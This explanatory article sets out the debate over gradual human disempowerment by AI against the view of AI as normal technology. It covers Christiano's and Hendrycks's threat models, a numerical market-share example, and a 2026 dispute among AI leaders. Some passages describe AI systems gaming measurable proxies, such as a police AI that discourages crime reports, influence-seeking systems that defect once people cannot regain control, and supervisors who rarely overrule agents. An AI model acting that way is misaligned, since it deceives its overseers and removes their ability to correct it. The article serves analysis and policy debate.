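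The argument about culture has the least evidence. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to die out. AI systems could write and spread ideas without needing human followers. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and some of those models could easily imitate it. But Sydney did little harm, and developers now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour.

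The fourth step extends the argument from jobs to political power. Suppose AI puts most people out of work, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. That replaces the lost wages, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. AI companies can also spend some of their growing profits on lobbying for lower taxes and looser rules. Robodebt showed how badly a government can treat people who depend on its payments, although a court challenge ended that scheme.

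### Earlier versions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar slow failure six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). He worried that AI would pursue whatever people can measure instead of what they want. A police force's AI, for example, might reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it. People would fix such problems at first, but the system would eventually become too complicated for anyone to correct. Some countries might try to slow down, but they would "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". Christiano also described a more sudden failure, in which AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating once people can no longer recover control.

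Dan Hendrycks made the comparison with evolution explicit in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that companies and armies will keep and copy the AI systems that help them win, and that this process will tend to favour selfish systems over considerate ones. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell argued the same year that automated companies may also prefer to trade with each other, because a partner that waits for a person's approval slows them down.

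In the discussion below the post, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would make AI pursue their intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted in the same discussion that a slow decline could last. He argued that if people had fairly trustworthy AI, they would use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage, and that if they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly all control.

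Shulman's objection also applies to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since people could ask their AI systems how to keep their influence. But knowing the answer would not be enough if each company or country lost by being the first to act on it, just as fleets still overfish even though people have long understood the problem.

### A numerical example

The second step of the argument works like natural selection. In this invented example, firms that delegate decisions to AI start with 10% of a market and grow 10% a year. The other firms start with 90% and grow 5% a year. After *t* years, the ratio of the delegating firms' sales to the others' sales is

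(10 / 90) × (1.10 / 1.05)^*t*

After 20 years the ratio is about 0.28, which gives the delegating firms about 22% of the market. After 50 years it is about 1.14, and they have 53%. The table shows what happens if the delegating firms grow at other rates while the other firms still grow 5% a year.

| Yearly growth of delegating firms | Their share after 20 years | Their share after 50 years | Time until they have half the market |
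|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12% | 15% | 232 years |
| 10% | 22% | 53% | 47 years |
| 20% | 62% | 99% | 16 years |

The argument assumes that delegating firms grow faster, so they gain market share by assumption. Any advantage that lasts forever will eventually give them almost the whole market. How quickly this happens depends on the size of the advantage. An advantage of one percentage point would have to last more than two centuries to give them half.

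The other firms also keep growing, and after 50 years they sell more than 11 times as much as at the start, even though their market share has roughly halved in the middle row. A customer who prefers to deal with people could still find plenty of firms run by them.

Delegation may spread faster than this because firms copy each other. Owners of office buildings, for example, could install automatic lifts before they lost all their tenants to buildings that already had them.

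Mistakes slow the process down. If errors by AI bankrupted about 4.5% of the delegating firms each year, those firms as a group would grow no faster than the others. But if only 1% went bankrupt each year, the group would still grow by almost 9% a year and take over the market, even though each firm would have about a 40% chance of going bankrupt within 50 years. Competition therefore eliminates reckless delegation but allows a good deal of risk. It also does little to discourage mistakes that harm someone outside the firm instead, such as a pedestrian or a borrower wrongly refused a loan.

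A rule that applies to every competitor can remove the advantage of replacing people. European airlines cannot undercut each other by letting one pilot sleep while the other flies alone, because regulators have not allowed any of them to. Armies have no regulator above them, so each has a reason to match its rivals' speed.

### The case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the main opposing view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They use "normal technology" to mean something like electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. They expect AI to become far more capable than it was in 2025. But inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it are separate steps, and rapid progress in the first does not make the other two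 equally fast.

Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electricity had hardly affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

AI adoption can also look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That figure is old, though, and one in five workers in Epoch AI's 2026 survey had handed at least one task almost entirely to AI.

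Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are serious. They had previously collected about 50 cases in which decisions about people relied on software that predicts their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these programs used decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to test because it is difficult to anticipate everything that could go wrong. A sepsis-detection tool from the health software company Epic, for example, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the tool had partly learned to recognise patients whose doctors had already found the problem.

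This is good evidence that hospitals and courts are slow to adopt advanced AI, but weaker evidence that they are slow to delegate decisions, because they can also delegate decisions to an old formula. Robodebt, for example, sent 20,000 notices a week using software that did little more than division.

Their second argument is that safety rules put a "speed limit" on every competitor at once, and that governments can add rules when new dangers appear. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, American regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too sharply. The rule limited the damage to investors without bringing back human traders to approve each order.

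Third, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control while their jobs change. As AI does more of the work, they expect people to spend more time setting its tasks, checking its results and limiting what it can do. They think this requires no drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. They present it as the most likely course rather than a certainty, and don't try to predict what would happen after AI becomes much more advanced.

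The main weakness of this forecast is that people can supervise AI without controlling it. The testers in Anthropic's experiment supervised an agent and approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. A company could employ more supervisors every year while those supervisors changed fewer decisions. Such a company could serve as evidence both for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people will move into supervision and for Kulveit and colleagues' view that people will lose influence.

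### Later replies and what would settle the question

*AI is not normal technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. The logic is fair, since we can infer little about where a process ends from a slow start. Electricity took decades to transform factories, but it could not decide what they should make.

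According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan has said he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box in 2025-26". Whether that has happened depends on how reliable the assistant has to be. Agents can now do many different jobs without special preparation, but the Princeton reliability study, which Kapoor worked on, found that even the best models it tested were inconsistent.

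The opposite complaint is that Kulveit and colleagues are too generous about the present. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, another forum post, questions whether civilisation is still organised around human flourishing and suggests that the decline may have begun long before AI. If so, AI would be accelerating an old problem, and keeping people in their jobs would not solve it. But Kulveit and colleagues claim only that today's institutions satisfy human preferences fairly well, and their argument requires only that things could get much worse.

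Some observations would fit both theories, such as companies using AI for more office work or coding. The following would better distinguish the two theories.

| What to observe | Would favour gradual disempowerment | Would favour normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Governments loosen them to keep up with rivals | Governments keep them, or tighten them after accidents |
| Companies that keep people in charge | They lose business to companies that don't | They survive, or win customers who want a person |
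| Human supervisors | They rarely change a decision | They have the time and authority to change decisions, and do |
| Public finances | Governments rely on AI companies for revenue and neglect voters | Governments still depend on most people's work |

Safety rules provide evidence for both sides. European regulators have kept the two-pilot rule, but the European Union has postponed oversight duties for high-risk AI, and Utah suspended its prescribing rules for Doctronic's chatbot. Utah's suspension is a limited trial, so it is weaker evidence than a permanent change.

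For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. KPMG's surveys count the companies that prohibit AI from making certain decisions, but not how many decisions AI makes.

Clear evidence of the problem might come only after people had lost the power to fix it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to act early, by requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing the revenue AI generates. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more it costs them, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

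### The dispute of November 2026

Until recently, few people outside AI safety research discussed whether people should deliberately hand power to AI. That changed on November 25, 2026, when Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees expect such a handover and often favour it. The report relied on people familiar with internal discussions and did not estimate how many employees hold this view.

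Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI, though society would need time to adapt. That month he also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. This is the military form of the argument from competition, because the reason for having the weapons is that the other side has them, whether or not they are desirable.

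In his denial the same day, Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task from start to finish. He compared AI government to autocracy, which he would reject even if it made decisions more efficiently. His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software (Mills 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He thought more autonomy was clearly desirable in many such cases and would save lives. But he said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, to protect jobs or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI without enough supervision.

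An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. Those remarks are compatible with the reply if "life-critical" decisions refers to tasks such as driving or diagnosis, but how autonomous weapons fit is less clear.

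Other AI leaders had already publicly taken the opposite side. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference in November. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

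Amodei was partly right about the products, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents that act with little supervision. The companies differ more in how they describe where this leads than in what they want to build.

### Forecasts and wishes

Much of the dispute mixes the forecast that people will hand power to AI with the judgement that they should. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, separated the two in a lecture at Harvard in October. He said that the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the main force directing society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes his explanation: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." Ball urged his audience to reject the idea. He published a version of the lecture in *The Silent Consensus*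 (Ball, 2026), stressing that the views were his own.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large company and fits Ball's description. This person expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said this was not the outcome he preferred, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived, and that it was better than everyone dying.

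| | Will people hand over power? | Should they? |
|---|---|---|
| Some Anthropic employees, as Mills reported | Yes | In many cases |
| The AI developer Teslo met | Yes | Not his preference |
| Kulveit and colleagues | A serious risk unless people act | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Not in the foreseeable future | No |

Wang's and Altman's statements belong in the last column, because someone can oppose a handover without predicting that it won't happen. A company can want people to stay in charge and still sell agents that make decisions for them, because its competitors will sell such agents anyway. The forecast can also help bring about a handover, because someone who believes that a handover is inevitable has little reason to give up market share to prevent it.

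Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, but it does not answer the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues. A benefits agency could let AI check claims this year, detect fraud next year and draft replies to appeals the year after. Each of these is a task, so no minister would have to propose that AI govern. But if officials stopped reading the files, the software would be deciding who receives benefits.

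On November 30, OpenAI responded to the wider debate with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before going beyond each new level of capability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on the limits. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* includes the principle that people should keep their autonomy even if this sometimes reduces economic growth or security.

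A limit that every developer accepted would work like the two-pilot rule, since no company would lose by respecting it. But a developer outside the agreement could gain an advantage over the rest. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, presumably because limits that evolve can keep rising. Even a fixed limit would restrict only how capable AI becomes, and companies could still hand more decisions to the models they already have.
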